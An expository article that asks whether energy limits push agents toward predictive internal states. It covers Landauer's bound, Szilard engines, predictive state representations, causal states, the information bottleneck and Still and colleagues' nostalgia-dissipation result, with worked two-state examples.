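# Predictive representations and thermodynamic efficiency: does saving energy push agents toward prediction?

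## The claim and the physics behind it

The thermodynamics of prediction is a line of research in statistical physics and information theory that relates how well a system's internal state predicts its surroundings to how much energy the system must use to operate. The system may be a protein molecule, a cell, an animal or a machine. Related work on decision-making and the brain deals with similar trade-offs, and writers often cite all of it together to support one general claim: an agent that must use energy for memory, computation and action does better energetically if its internal state predicts what will happen next. For example, a bacterium swimming through patchy nutrients uses energy to keep a chemical record of recent concentrations. The record can make up for that energy only if recent concentrations help predict what the bacterium will encounter in the next second.

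The claim has at least three readings. The weakest is that efficient memory must be predictive. It assumes the system has a memory and concerns only what that memory contains. In *The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012), Still, Sivak and colleagues derived a result of this kind for systems that respond to a fluctuating signal without influencing it. If the system's state retains information about the signal that does not help predict the signal's next value, the amount of that information sets a minimum on the energy wasted.

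A stronger reading is that efficient agents must have memory. The weak reading does not imply this, since a system without memory stores no useless information. For the stronger reading to hold, memory would have to bring in energy that a memoryless system could not get. In some settings it does. The 2018 paper *Biochemical Szilard engines for memory-limited inference* analyses a device whose memory lets it draw on free energy held in correlations between successive inputs. But *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still, 2017) found that an engine running at one fixed temperature can minimise its waste equally well by keeping no information and doing no work.

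On the remaining, causal reading, resource limits make agents become predictive. A theorem about the best possible design does not establish whether evolution, learning or training will reach that design, and an agent short of energy can save energy in other ways, such as doing less. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) proposes a version of the causal reading as a hypothesis about agents that cannot stop interacting with their environment.

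### Entropy, relative entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a coin toss, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain the outcome is. The natural logarithm gives entropy in units called nats. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.6931 nats, which is by definition one bit. A coin that lands heads one time in three has an entropy of 0.6365 nats, or about 0.92 bits.

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q. It is defined as D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the biased coin relative to a fair one, it is 0.6931 − 0.6365, or about 0.057 nats.

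Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose one coin lands heads one time in three and another two times in three, and somebody picks one at random and tosses it. For an onlooker who can't tell the coins apart, the toss is fair and has an entropy of 0.6931 nats. For an onlooker who has read the coin's label, the entropy is only 0.6365 nats. The difference, 0.057 nats, is the mutual information between label and outcome. It is symmetric, so learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about the label by the same average amount. When one variable is a system's present state and the other is what its surroundings do next, mutual information measures how well the state predicts the surroundings.

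### Szilard's engine

Leo Szilard's 1929 thought experiment connects these quantities to work. His engine is a box containing a single gas particle, in contact with a heat bath (surroundings at temperature T). An operator slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half holds the particle, and lets the partition move like a piston towards the empty half. The particle keeps striking the piston, and the bath replaces the energy it loses. A one-particle gas exerts a pressure of kT divided by its volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up that pressure as the volume doubles gives kT ln 2 of work. At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so each cycle yields about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

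The operator has to know which way to let the piston move and remember this until the expansion ends. According to Still, Szilard therefore held that the engine needs a memory as well as a measurement.

A less reliable measurement allows less work to be extracted. *Information Thermodynamics*, a 2011 text, gives the general limit on the extra work as kT times I, where I is the mutual information, in nats, that the measurement yields. A perfect measurement of which half the particle is in yields ln 2 nats, and so allows at most kT ln 2 of extra work. A detector that names the correct half only two times in three yields 0.057 nats, and so allows at most 0.057 kT.

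Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, built a Szilard engine from two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 K, with one extra electron that could hop between them. They began each cycle with the electron equally likely to be on either island. They detected which island it was on, trapped it there by rapidly changing a voltage, and then slowly returned the voltage to its starting value. During this slow return, the electron's thermally driven hops drew heat from the bath. Over 2,944 cycles, they extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle. They calculated that the same manipulations without the measurement would have consumed 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle.

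### Landauer's bound

Over a full cycle the engine appears to turn heat from a single bath entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Szilard assumed that measurement always produces some entropy, as *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, a 2025 introduction, explains. Charles Bennett later argued that measurement can in principle produce no entropy, and that the unavoidable entropy production occurs when the operator clears the memory. His argument rested on a principle Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961.

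Landauer's argument starts with a one-bit memory that holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so has entropy ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, brings that entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. They gain it as heat, at least kT ln 2 per bit, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Clearing the memory therefore takes at least as much work as a perfect Szilard engine extracts. According to arguments cited by Still, this work can be needed to make the memory or to erase it, depending on the set-up, but the second law holds for the whole cycle either way.

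Nobody tested the bound for about fifty years. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe an early test in detail in *Information and thermodynamics*. They held a silica bead in water with a laser that switched rapidly between two spots, giving the bead two resting places, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the two, pushed the bead towards the 0 side by moving the surrounding water, and raised the barrier again. Slower pushes released less heat. Extrapolating the average heat to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.693 kT. The average excludes the runs, at most 5 per cent, in which the bead ended up on the wrong side.

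Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They tracked a particle with a camera and applied computed electric forces, which allowed a higher barrier than the laser trap had. In the slow limit, erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the landscape. The particle could then end up on either side, so the procedure erased nothing, and the work fell to 0.05 kT. Some single erasures take less work than kT ln 2, and a few can even return energy, because the bound applies to the average.

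*Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer, 2017) reports an experiment that tested the biased-coin case by erasing a memory whose particle started on the left one time in three. The predicted work is kT times the coin's entropy, or 0.64 kT, and the measured work was 0.58 ± 0.07 kT. A procedure that starts by lowering the barrier takes kT ln 2 of work, as much as erasing a full bit, however lopsided the starting odds are. To use less, the experimenters first had to stretch the energy landscape to match those odds.

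### Free energy away from equilibrium

A particle known to sit in one half of a box can do work, just as a compressed gas can. Nonequilibrium free energy puts a number on that ability. For a system with average energy E and entropy H, in nats, it is

F = E − kT H.

Left alone with the bath, the system relaxes to equilibrium, where F takes its lowest value, F_eq. Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, set out the relation for any other state:

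F − F_eq = kT D(p‖p_eq).

Here p is the system's actual distribution over its states and p_eq is the equilibrium distribution. At equilibrium, a state with energy ε has probability exp[−(ε − F_eq)/kT], so −kT ln p_eq equals ε − F_eq. The relative entropy times kT is the average of kT ln(p/p_eq) over p, so substituting for p_eq gives E − kT H − F_eq.

This excess counts as stored work because an ideal procedure can recover all of it. The operator first quickly shifts the system's energy levels, before the distribution can change, to values for which the current distribution is the equilibrium one. The operator then returns the levels to their original values slowly enough for the system to stay at equilibrium throughout.

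Esposito and Van den Broeck illustrate the point with a gas of N particles confined to the left half of a box. The relative entropy of this state to the evenly spread gas is N ln 2. If the wall moves as a piston, the gas delivers N kT ln 2 of work as it expands. Removing the wall instead loses that work. With N = 1, the confined gas is Szilard's engine just after the measurement.

A two-state memory whose states have equal energies and the same probabilities as the biased coin stores 0.057 kT of free energy. A memory in a definite state stores kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. Resetting the first memory to a definite state therefore takes the difference, about 0.64 kT, which is the amount Gavrilov and colleagues set out to measure.

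Dissipation is the work put into a system that cannot be recovered. It equals the total work put in minus the rise in the system's nonequilibrium free energy, and it differs from the heat released. Erasing one bit infinitely slowly releases kT ln 2 of heat but dissipates nothing, because the kT ln 2 of work put in can be recovered from the reset memory. Still and colleagues state their result about prediction in terms of dissipation and use that result to derive a stricter version of Landauer's bound.

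### Minimum cost and actual cost

All these figures are minimums, and real devices exceed them for several reasons, one of which is speed. In the experiment by Bérut and colleagues, the excess over the minimum was inversely proportional to the duration of the push. Their fitted curve puts a ten-second erasure at about 1.5 kT, more than twice the minimum.

A device can also waste energy because it suits the wrong input statistics. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics for Thermodynamics of Computation*, a 2019 chapter, separates the Landauer cost, which depends only on the operation and the distribution of inputs, from a "mismatch cost", which also depends on the distribution for which the device works best. For example, the unstretched procedure for the lopsided memory suits a fair coin, so with odds of one to two it wastes 0.057 kT, the relative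 entropy between the actual odds and even odds. A device can thus save energy by fitting the statistics of its inputs, but this is a weaker property than predicting the next input from the last.

Constraints on how a device is built raise the energy cost further. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, a 2023 article, calls Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, because a process can reach it only if nothing restricts how it runs, and real computers are tightly restricted. In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the lowest energy of an elementary switching operation at roughly 1,000 kT. Biology works closer to the minimum. By Still and colleagues' figures, splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 20 kT. Laboratory tests of Landauer's bound count only the energy exchanged between the particle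 and the bath, and leave out what the laser, camera and computer use.

A theorem can show that useless memory raises the minimum energy a device must use, but whether removing that memory would noticeably reduce a working device's total energy use depends on how much of the total the minimum makes up.

### Three meanings of cost

Writers on prediction and efficiency use the word "cost" for three quantities, and only one of them is energy. Still and her colleagues mean physical heat or lost work, in joules. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, whose theory of bounded rationality concerns decision-makers with limited resources, mean an abstract information cost, the relative entropy between an agent's default choices and its choices after deliberating. A parameter β converts that cost into units of utility; it is not the 1/kT that β usually stands for in physics. In Karl Friston's free-energy principle,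 a theory of how organisms persist, the cost is statistical surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an observation.

The biased coin shows why the three are easy to confuse. A two-state memory with the coin's odds stores 0.057 kT of work. An agent that moves from choosing evenly between two options to choosing them with those odds has an information cost of 0.057 nats. An observer who expects a fair coin and watches this one has, on average, 0.057 nats more surprise per toss than an observer who knows the bias. All three numbers are the same relative entropy, but only the memory's figure comes with a temperature, which converts it to about 2.3 × 10⁻²² joules at 300 K. Assigning an energy to the agent's choice or the observer's surprise requires a further argument about the physical machinery that does the choosing or observing.

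## Representing a system's state by what it predicts

Any argument that energy limits favour prediction needs a definition of a predictive state and a measure of how much information it holds. Computer scientists and physicists have developed several such definitions and measures, mostly for purposes unrelated to energy. One simple random process, the golden mean process, is enough to compare them.

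The process produces a string of 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, the next symbol is always 0, so two 1s never occur in a row. A typical stretch is 0010100100010. There are 2 possible strings of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four. The ratio between successive counts approaches the golden mean, about 1.618, which gives the process its name.

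Every 1 follows a 0, and half of all 0s lead to a 1, so over a long run two thirds of the symbols are 0s and one third are 1s. An observer who knows only these frequencies has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, the same as for a toss of the biased coin. An observer who has seen the last symbol has one bit of uncertainty after a 0 and none after a 1. Since two thirds of the symbols are 0s, the average is 2/3 bit. Knowing earlier symbols doesn't reduce this, so 2/3 bit is also the entropy rate, the uncertainty about each new symbol given the whole past.

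### Predictive state representations

Most models of a changing system describe its state by what is true of it now, such as its position or a hidden mode. Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), proposed describing it by what would happen if an agent took various actions next. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "take action a₁, observe o₁, take action a₂, observe o₂". The test's prediction is the probability of getting the listed observations if the agent takes the listed actions. A predictive state representation is a vector of predictions for a set of tests, where these predictions are enough to work out the prediction for every other test.

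Singh, James and Rudary, in *Predictive State Representations* (2004), explain how a few tests can determine infinitely many. They start from an infinite table with a row for every possible history (the actions and observations so far) and a column for every test. Each entry is p(t|h), the probability that test t succeeds after history h. Suppose the table has rank k, meaning that weighted sums of some k columns reproduce all the others. The tests at the head of those k columns are the core tests, Q. The state after history h is the row of their predictions, p(Q|h), and every test t has a column of weights m_t, the same after every history, such that

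p(t|h) = p(Q|h) m_t.

When the agent takes action a and observes o, the prediction for each core test q changes by the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

p(q|hao) = p(aoq|h) / p(ao|h) = p(Q|h) m_aoq / p(Q|h) m_ao.

The numerator is the old prediction for the test "a, o, then q", and the denominator is the old prediction for "a, o". The agent can compute both from the old vector, so it can discard the history and keep only k numbers.

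The golden mean process has no actions, so a test is just a string of future symbols. Its table has rank 2, and the single symbols 0 and 1 can serve as core tests. The vector [p(0|h), p(1|h)] is [1/2, 1/2] after a 0 and [1, 0] after a 1. The probability of any longer string is a weighted sum of these two entries. For example, p(00|h) is half of p(0|h), and p(10|h) equals p(1|h) because a 0 always follows a 1. When a 1 arrives, the update rule gives p(10|h)/p(1|h) = 1 for the first entry and p(11|h)/p(1|h) = 0 for the second, which matches the vector [1, 0] above.

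A hidden Markov model describes the same process with hidden states that produce the symbols, and its user tracks the probability that the system is in each state. The version with actions is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Littman and colleagues proved that a linear predictive state representation never needs more core tests than the system's smallest POMDP has states. This is because each test in a model with n hidden states has a list of n success probabilities, one for each state, and at most n such lists can be linearly independent.

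Predictive state representations can exactly describe some systems that no finite hidden Markov model can. Singh and colleagues cite one, constructed by Herbert Jaeger, for which three core tests are enough. They attribute the difference to the update parameters, which can be negative in a predictive state representation but not in a hidden Markov model.

Negative weights appear in an example that Littman and colleagues call float/reset. The system occupies one of five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end, and always produces the observation 0. The action "reset" moves it to the far right, and produces a 1 only if it was already there. The probability that a reset produces a 1 is 1 immediately after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four. It keeps falling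 towards 0.2 with more floats, so no model based on a fixed number of past steps can be exact.

Five core tests are enough to represent the state. The tests are whether a reset gives a 1 if made now or after one, two, three or four floats. After each float, each of the first four predictions takes the old value of the next, and the fifth becomes a weighted sum of all five old values, with weights 0.0625, −0.0625, −0.75, 0.75 and 1. If the predictions start at 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, the fifth becomes 0.3125, which is the correct probability of a 1 from a reset after five floats. If the update can be nonlinear, the first two tests are enough.

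Predictive state representations were meant to improve learning. Hidden states can't be observed, and algorithms that fit them to data often settle on poor solutions, whereas predictions about observations can be compared with data. Littman and colleagues also hoped that predictions would generalise well, but left it to later work to show that these advantages were real. They considered only predicting a system, not controlling it, and included no reward. *Learning Predictive State Representations* (2003) introduced the first learning algorithm. The original literature on these representations concerns learning and modelling, not energy, and gives no physical reason for an agent to adopt one.

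### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

Physicists came to a similar idea while looking for a measure of complexity. Peter Grassberger had proposed measuring a process's complexity by the least information an optimal predictor must take from its past. James Crutchfield and Karl Young then found a procedure for constructing that predictor, according to the 2003 overview *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*. Their theory is called computational mechanics, by analogy with the theory of abstract automata.

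Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the symbols produced by each move.

The golden mean process has two causal states. State A contains every history that ends in 0, and state B every history that ends in 1. From A, the process either produces a 0 and stays in A or produces a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always produces a 0 and returns to A. It spends two thirds of its time in A. Both states are recurrent, meaning the process keeps returning to them. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) also describes transient states, which an observer passes through before learning which recurrent state the process is in. The golden mean process has one transient state, with the predictive vector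 [2/3, 1/3]. The observer starts there and leaves after the first symbol, which shows whether the process is in A or B.

In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the smallest memory that predicts as well as the whole past. They measure a memory's size by the entropy of its state, which they call statistical complexity. The golden mean process has a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits because its two causal states have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

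Their proof compares the causal states with any rival way of sorting histories into states. If a rival state contains histories from two different causal states, its distribution over futures is a mixture of two different distributions. The entropy of a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts, so the rival predicts less well. A rival that predicts equally well must therefore keep each of its states inside a single causal state. The rival's state then determines the causal state, so the rival's memory has at least as much entropy. Shalizi and Crutchfield also show that a rival that matches the causal states in both prediction and memory entropy is the same set of states under other labels, apart from histories with zero probability.

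In the golden mean process, the last two symbols can be 00, 01 or 10, each with probability 1/3, so a memory that stores them has an entropy of 1.585 bits. It predicts no better than the causal states, because 00 and 10 both belong to state A. The additional 0.667 bits only distinguish 00 from 10, and that difference has no effect on the future.

The theorem has limits that matter for agents. It applies only to discrete-time processes that are stationary, meaning their statistics do not change over time, and to memories that are functions of the past. It also assumes that the memory must predict the entire future, which is the most demanding task. A device that needs to predict only the next few symbols can merge causal states whose predictions differ only further ahead, and so use less memory.

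### Memory size and predictive information

A memory can store more information than it provides about the future. In *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby use predictive information, the mutual information between past and future, to measure how much the past reveals about what comes next. When each symbol depends only on the one before, this equals the mutual information between neighbouring symbols. In the golden mean process, seeing the last symbol lowers the uncertainty about the next from 0.918 to 0.667 bits, so the predictive information is 0.252 bits, less than a third of what the optimal predictor stores.

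The excess of 0.667 bits is information about the present causal state that cannot be recovered even from the whole future. If the next symbol is a 1, the state must be A. If it is a 0, which happens two thirds of the time, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols do not help because the process is in A after any 0. This leaves one bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time, or 2/3 bit on average. The predictor still has to store this information because, before the next symbol arrives, it must distinguish a state in which a 0 is certain from one in which it is not, even though a 0 will often follow either.

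Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that predictive information, which they call excess entropy, cannot exceed statistical complexity. The two are equal in a process that repeats with a fixed period. For example, a string that alternates between 0 and 1 has one bit of each. Both are zero for a sequence of fair coin tosses, because it has only one causal state.

Most of the information an observer collects over a long time does not help predict the future. A run of 100 symbols from the golden mean process has an entropy of 66.9 bits, of which 0.252 bits are informative about later symbols. Bialek and colleagues show that for any stationary process, the predictive share shrinks towards zero as the record grows. But if the process has unknown parameters that an observer could learn, the total predictive information keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of observations, so a memory of fixed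 size cannot hold all of it indefinitely. For a coin of unknown bias, the total rises by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles.

Bialek and colleagues argue that because acting takes time, sensory data can guide an action only as far as they predict conditions at the moment of acting, and that the rest "is useless to the organism". This is a good reason to call information that doesn't predict useless, but not to think that keeping it takes energy.

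### The information bottleneck

Causal states preserve every bit of predictive information, whatever memory that takes. An agent with limited memory might do better to predict slightly worse from a much smaller record. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in *The information bottleneck method* (1999), is a way of finding the best compromise. It compresses data X into a summary T while keeping information about a relevant variable Y. The method chooses the probabilities p(t|x), which say how likely each summary is for given data, so as to minimise

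I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the information that the summary keeps about the data, and the second is its information about the relevant variable, multiplied by a weight β. This weight sets how many bits of memory a bit of relevant information is worth, and it is different from both the 1/kT of physics and Ortega and Braun's parameter. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the curve obtained by plotting the two amounts of information for every β. The curve shows the maximum relevant information available for each amount of memory.

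For prediction, X is the past and Y is the future. In the golden mean process the past matters only through the last symbol, and so it is possible to work out the best memories by hand:

| Memory | Information about the past (bits) | Information about the future (bits) | Value of β at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | below 2.71 |
| Registers half of the 1s, at random | 0.317 | 0.109 | 3.15 |
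| Registers every 1 | 0.918 | 0.252 | approached as β grows without limit |

Below a β of 2.71, the best memory stores nothing. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) describes the same behaviour in general: at low β no information passes through the bottleneck, and more passes through as β rises. Above the threshold, the best memory for this process records some of the 1s. Recording a 1 is more useful for prediction because the next symbol is then certain, whereas after a 0 it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A memory that records half of the 1s needs 2.9 bits about the past for each bit about the future, compared with 3.65 for the complete record.

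A system with limited memory may therefore predict only partially, or not at all. How much memory is worthwhile depends on β, and the bottleneck method does not supply its value. Susanne Still later derived the same kind of trade-off from the work output of an engine, which gives β a physical meaning.

At the other extreme, a very large β recovers the causal states. Bialek and colleagues point out that the smallest summary of the past that keeps all the predictive information has an entropy equal to the statistical complexity. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) uses an algorithm modelled on the bottleneck algorithm to approximate causal states.

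### From prediction to thermodynamics

The papers that connect prediction with energy use these physical and information-theoretic ideas, not predictive state representations. Still and colleagues use the information that a system's state carries about a signal's next value. *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* (Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu, 2021) uses epsilon-machines as the models inside agents that extract work from a sequence of symbols. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (Garner, 2021) uses computational mechanics to derive the minimum work that a device's memory requires while the device writes a pattern.

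For a process without actions, some of their results do apply to a predictive state representation. Two histories give the same vector of core-test predictions exactly when they belong to the same causal state. In the golden mean process, the vector [1/2, 1/2] corresponds to state A and [1, 0] to state B. A physical memory that stored only the current vector would have the same entropy as one that stored the causal state, and any bound that depends only on the memory's statistics would be the same for both.

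The number of core tests, by contrast, has no direct thermodynamic meaning. Float/reset needs five, but its vector takes a different value for every number of floats since the last reset, and that number has no limit. The number of bits needed to store the vector depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that resets at random on half of its steps needs 2 bits on average, and one that resets on a tenth of them needs 4.7. Landauer's bound applies to these bits, which more than double between the two agents while the number of core tests stays at five.

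Another difference is that a predictive state representation must be exact, giving the right probability for every test. Garner similarly requires the memory of a device that generates a pattern to hold everything in the past that matters to the future. He contrasts this with the bottleneck, which allows imperfect memories. An agent that only needs to save energy doesn't have to meet either requirement, and its best memory may not support exact prediction.

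Actions cause the most difficulty. Predictive state representations account for them, since every test specifies what the agent does, but Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems and the golden mean process concern a sequence the observer cannot influence. Garner mentions later work by Nix Barnett and Crutchfield that extends the theory to systems with inputs and outputs. Even so, a bound on the energy needed to follow a fixed sequence does not automatically hold for an agent whose next observation depends on its last action.

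## Still and colleagues: memory that does not predict costs energy

In the simplest case, the system cannot influence the signal it responds to. Still and colleagues proved that, in this case, the average work lost each time the signal changes is kT times the difference between the information the system's state holds about the signal's old value and the information it holds about the new one.

### A system driven by a random signal

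At step t, the system has a state s_t and the signal has a value x_t. The system's energy, E(s, x), depends on both, just as a polar molecule's energy depends on which way it points and on the electric field around it. A heat bath at temperature T surrounds the system, which starts at equilibrium with the signal's first value. Then two kinds of step alternate.

In a work step, the signal changes from x_t to x_{t+1} while the system's state stays at s_t. The resulting change in the system's energy, E(s_t, x_{t+1}) − E(s_t, x_t), is the work the signal does on it. In a relaxation step, the signal stays at x_{t+1} while the system moves from s_t to s_{t+1}. The probability of each move depends only on s_t and x_{t+1}. Any energy the system gains or loses in this step is heat exchanged with the bath.

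The signal can follow any random process, and the system needs no knowledge of that process. The system's state responds to the signal and so comes to hold information about it. If the signal's successive values are related, the state also holds information about future values, without the system having to calculate a forecast. Still and colleagues call this an implicit model of the environment.

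In a small example, the signal and the system can each be A or B. The signal flips with probability 0.1 at each work step. The system's energy is kT ln 9, or about 2.2 kT, lower when its state matches the signal. At equilibrium, this makes a match nine times as likely as a mismatch. The system reaches equilibrium in every relaxation step, so it ends each one matching the signal 90 per cent of the time.

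Still and colleagues define the system's memory as I_mem = I[s_t, x_t], the mutual information between its state and the signal's present value. Its predictive power is I_pred = I[s_t, x_{t+1}], the mutual information between the same state and the signal's next value. In the example, both system states are equally likely overall, so the state has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Knowing the present signal value reduces the uncertainty about the state to 0.325 nats, so the memory is 0.368 nats. After the next work step, the old state matches the new signal value with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Knowing the new value therefore leaves 0.471 nats of uncertainty about the old state, so the predictive power is 0.222 nats.

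The difference between memory and predictive power is the nonpredictive information, which Still and colleagues also call nostalgia. Here it is 0.146 nats.

### Why nostalgia wastes work

To find the dissipation in a single work step, Still and colleagues subtract the rise in nonequilibrium free energy from the work, averaging both over the system's states and the signal's values. The average work is

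W = ⟨E(s_t, x_{t+1})⟩ − ⟨E(s_t, x_t)⟩.

In the free energy, the relevant entropy is H[s|x], the uncertainty about the system's state for someone who knows the signal's present value. The free energy therefore changes by

ΔF = ⟨E(s_t, x_{t+1})⟩ − ⟨E(s_t, x_t)⟩ − kT (H[s_t|x_{t+1}] − H[s_t|x_t]).

Subtracting ΔF from W cancels the energies and leaves only the entropies:

W_diss (work step) = kT (H[s_t|x_{t+1}] − H[s_t|x_t]) = kT (I_mem − I_pred).

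The last equality holds because each mutual information equals H[s_t] minus one of these conditional entropies, and H[s_t] stays the same while only the signal changes.

In the example, the chance of a mismatch rises from 0.10 to 0.18 in a work step. The signal therefore does 0.08 × 2.197 = 0.176 kT of work on average. Of this, 0.029 kT becomes free energy. The remaining 0.146 kT is lost because the new signal value is a poorer guide to the system's state than the old one was, and a system yields less work when its state is more uncertain.

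This calculation assumes that whoever might recover the work knows only the signal's present value. Someone who also knew the previous value would know whether the signal had just flipped, and would be as certain about the system's state as before the work step. For them, that step loses nothing, and all 0.176 kT stays recoverable until the system relaxes. The signal does the same work whatever the observer knows, so the equality between nostalgia and waste partly results from how Still and colleagues divide the loss between work steps and relaxation steps.

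### Total dissipation and the refined Landauer bound

Relaxation also loses free energy. After a work step, the system is out of equilibrium with the signal, so it holds excess free energy. This excess falls as the system relaxes, and none of the lost energy is captured as work. In the example, the chance of a match returns from 0.82 to 0.90, which loses 0.029 kT.

Adding up the losses over a whole sequence of steps gives

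W_diss = kT (I_mem − I_pred) + relaxation loss ≥ kT (I_mem − I_pred),

where I_mem and I_pred are now totals over all the work steps. Nostalgia thus equals the waste in the work steps, but only sets a minimum for the total waste. The two-state system dissipates 0.176 kT per step in total, or about 7.3 × 10⁻²² joules at 300 K. This equals the work that the signal does, because the system's average energy and entropy return to the same values after each pair of steps.

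Still and colleagues use this inequality to tighten Landauer's bound. Let I_erased be the amount by which H[s|x] falls between the start and the end of the process. Landauer's bound requires the system to release heat of at least kT times I_erased. The refined version is

heat released ≥ kT (I_erased + I_mem − I_pred).

I_erased is the uncertainty lost about the system's own state, while nostalgia is information about the signal. Once the two-state system has settled into a steady pattern, its entropy is the same at the end of every relaxation step, so it erases nothing and Landauer's original bound would let it run without releasing any heat. The refined bound requires it to release at least 0.146 kT of heat per step. For a device that erases one bit while its nostalgia adds up to the same 0.146 nats, the minimum heat rises from 0.693 to 0.839 kT.

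The extra term is zero if the signal takes the same course every time, because there is then no uncertainty about it for the system's state to reduce. The laser-trap and feedback-trap experiments on Landauer's bound repeated a fixed erasure procedure, so they did not test the refinement.

Garner derived the same one-step bound from Landauer's principle, without specifying which energy changes count as work and which as heat. He considers a "forecaster", a device that reads a pattern without altering it and has a perfectly predictive memory. His setting overlaps only partly with that of Still and colleagues, who allow imperfect prediction but have the signal advance one step at a time.

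For the golden mean process, the smallest fully predictive memory holds 0.667 bits (0.462 nats) more about the symbol just read than about the next one, so by the bound it wastes at least 0.462 kT of work per symbol. A smaller memory that registers only half of the 1s has a minimum of only 0.144 kT. The best possible predictor of this process therefore has more nostalgia than a worse one, even though Still and colleagues write that a computing device with memory must be "maximally predictive" to approach Landauer's limit.

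### Changing the coupling and the signal

The same two-state calculation works for other energy gaps and other signals. In the table, memory is in nats and losses are in units of kT, all per step. The system relaxes completely in each step.

| Chance that the signal flips | Match after relaxing | Memory | Predictive power | Nostalgia | Relaxation loss | Total dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
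| 0.1 | 90% | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.146 | 0.029 | 0.176 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 | 1.758 | 1.758 |

The first and third rows illustrate the case Still and colleagues have in mind. Both systems hold 0.368 nats of information about the present signal value. Most of that information also applies to the next value when the signal changes slowly, but none of it does when the signal is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the system then dissipates five times as much energy.

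In the second row, the energy gap is only 0.85 kT, so the signal affects the system less. Total dissipation falls by four fifths, and predictive power falls by about three quarters. Dissipation per nat of predictive power also falls, from 0.79 to 0.65 kT. With no energy gap, the signal does no work, and the system neither predicts nor dissipates anything. A system that only needed to waste less energy would therefore do best to stop responding to the signal.

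In the last row, the signal flips at every step, so the present value determines the next one. The system's memory holds as much information about the next value as about the present one, so its nostalgia is zero. But eliminating nostalgia is not enough to make the system efficient. It dissipates ten times as much as the system in the first row, because each flip leaves it in the wrong state 90 per cent of the time, and it then releases the energy as heat. The system's state contains information about the flip, but its response depends only on the present signal, so it can't prepare for the next one.

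### How much of the dissipation nostalgia accounts for

Nostalgia makes up 83 per cent of the total dissipation in the first row of the table, 42 per cent in the third and none in the last. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, studied what determines this share. They looked at long-run averages for two-state systems and two-state signals, with time steps so short that both effectively change in continuous time.

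In their simplest model, the signal switches between its values at a rate κ_env. The system moves into the matching state at a rate k₊ and out of it at a lower rate k₋, and the energy gap is kT ln(k₊/k₋). Quenneville and Sivak take the lower rate as the system's characteristic speed, k_sys, because it limits how fast the system reaches equilibrium. For this model, nostalgia's share of total dissipation works out as

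share = ln[(κ_env + k₊)/(κ_env + k₋)] / ln(k₊/k₋).

When the energy gap is much smaller than kT, the two system rates are almost equal and the share becomes

1/(1 + κ_env/k_sys).

Quenneville and Sivak found that this is also the lowest share possible for a given k_sys and κ_env, because the share rises with the energy gap. If the signal switches at rate k_sys, for instance, nostalgia accounts for at least half of the dissipation, and for 73 per cent when the energy gap is kT ln 9.

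The speed of the signal has the largest effect on nostalgia's share of the total waste. If the signal switches much more slowly than the system relaxes, the share approaches 100 per cent whatever the energy gap, so nostalgia is a good estimate of the total waste. If the signal switches 100 times faster than k_sys, the lower bound on the share is about 1 per cent, and with an energy gap of kT ln 9 the share is 3.5 per cent. A fast signal changes before the system can follow it, so the system holds little information about the signal and most of the loss occurs during relaxation.

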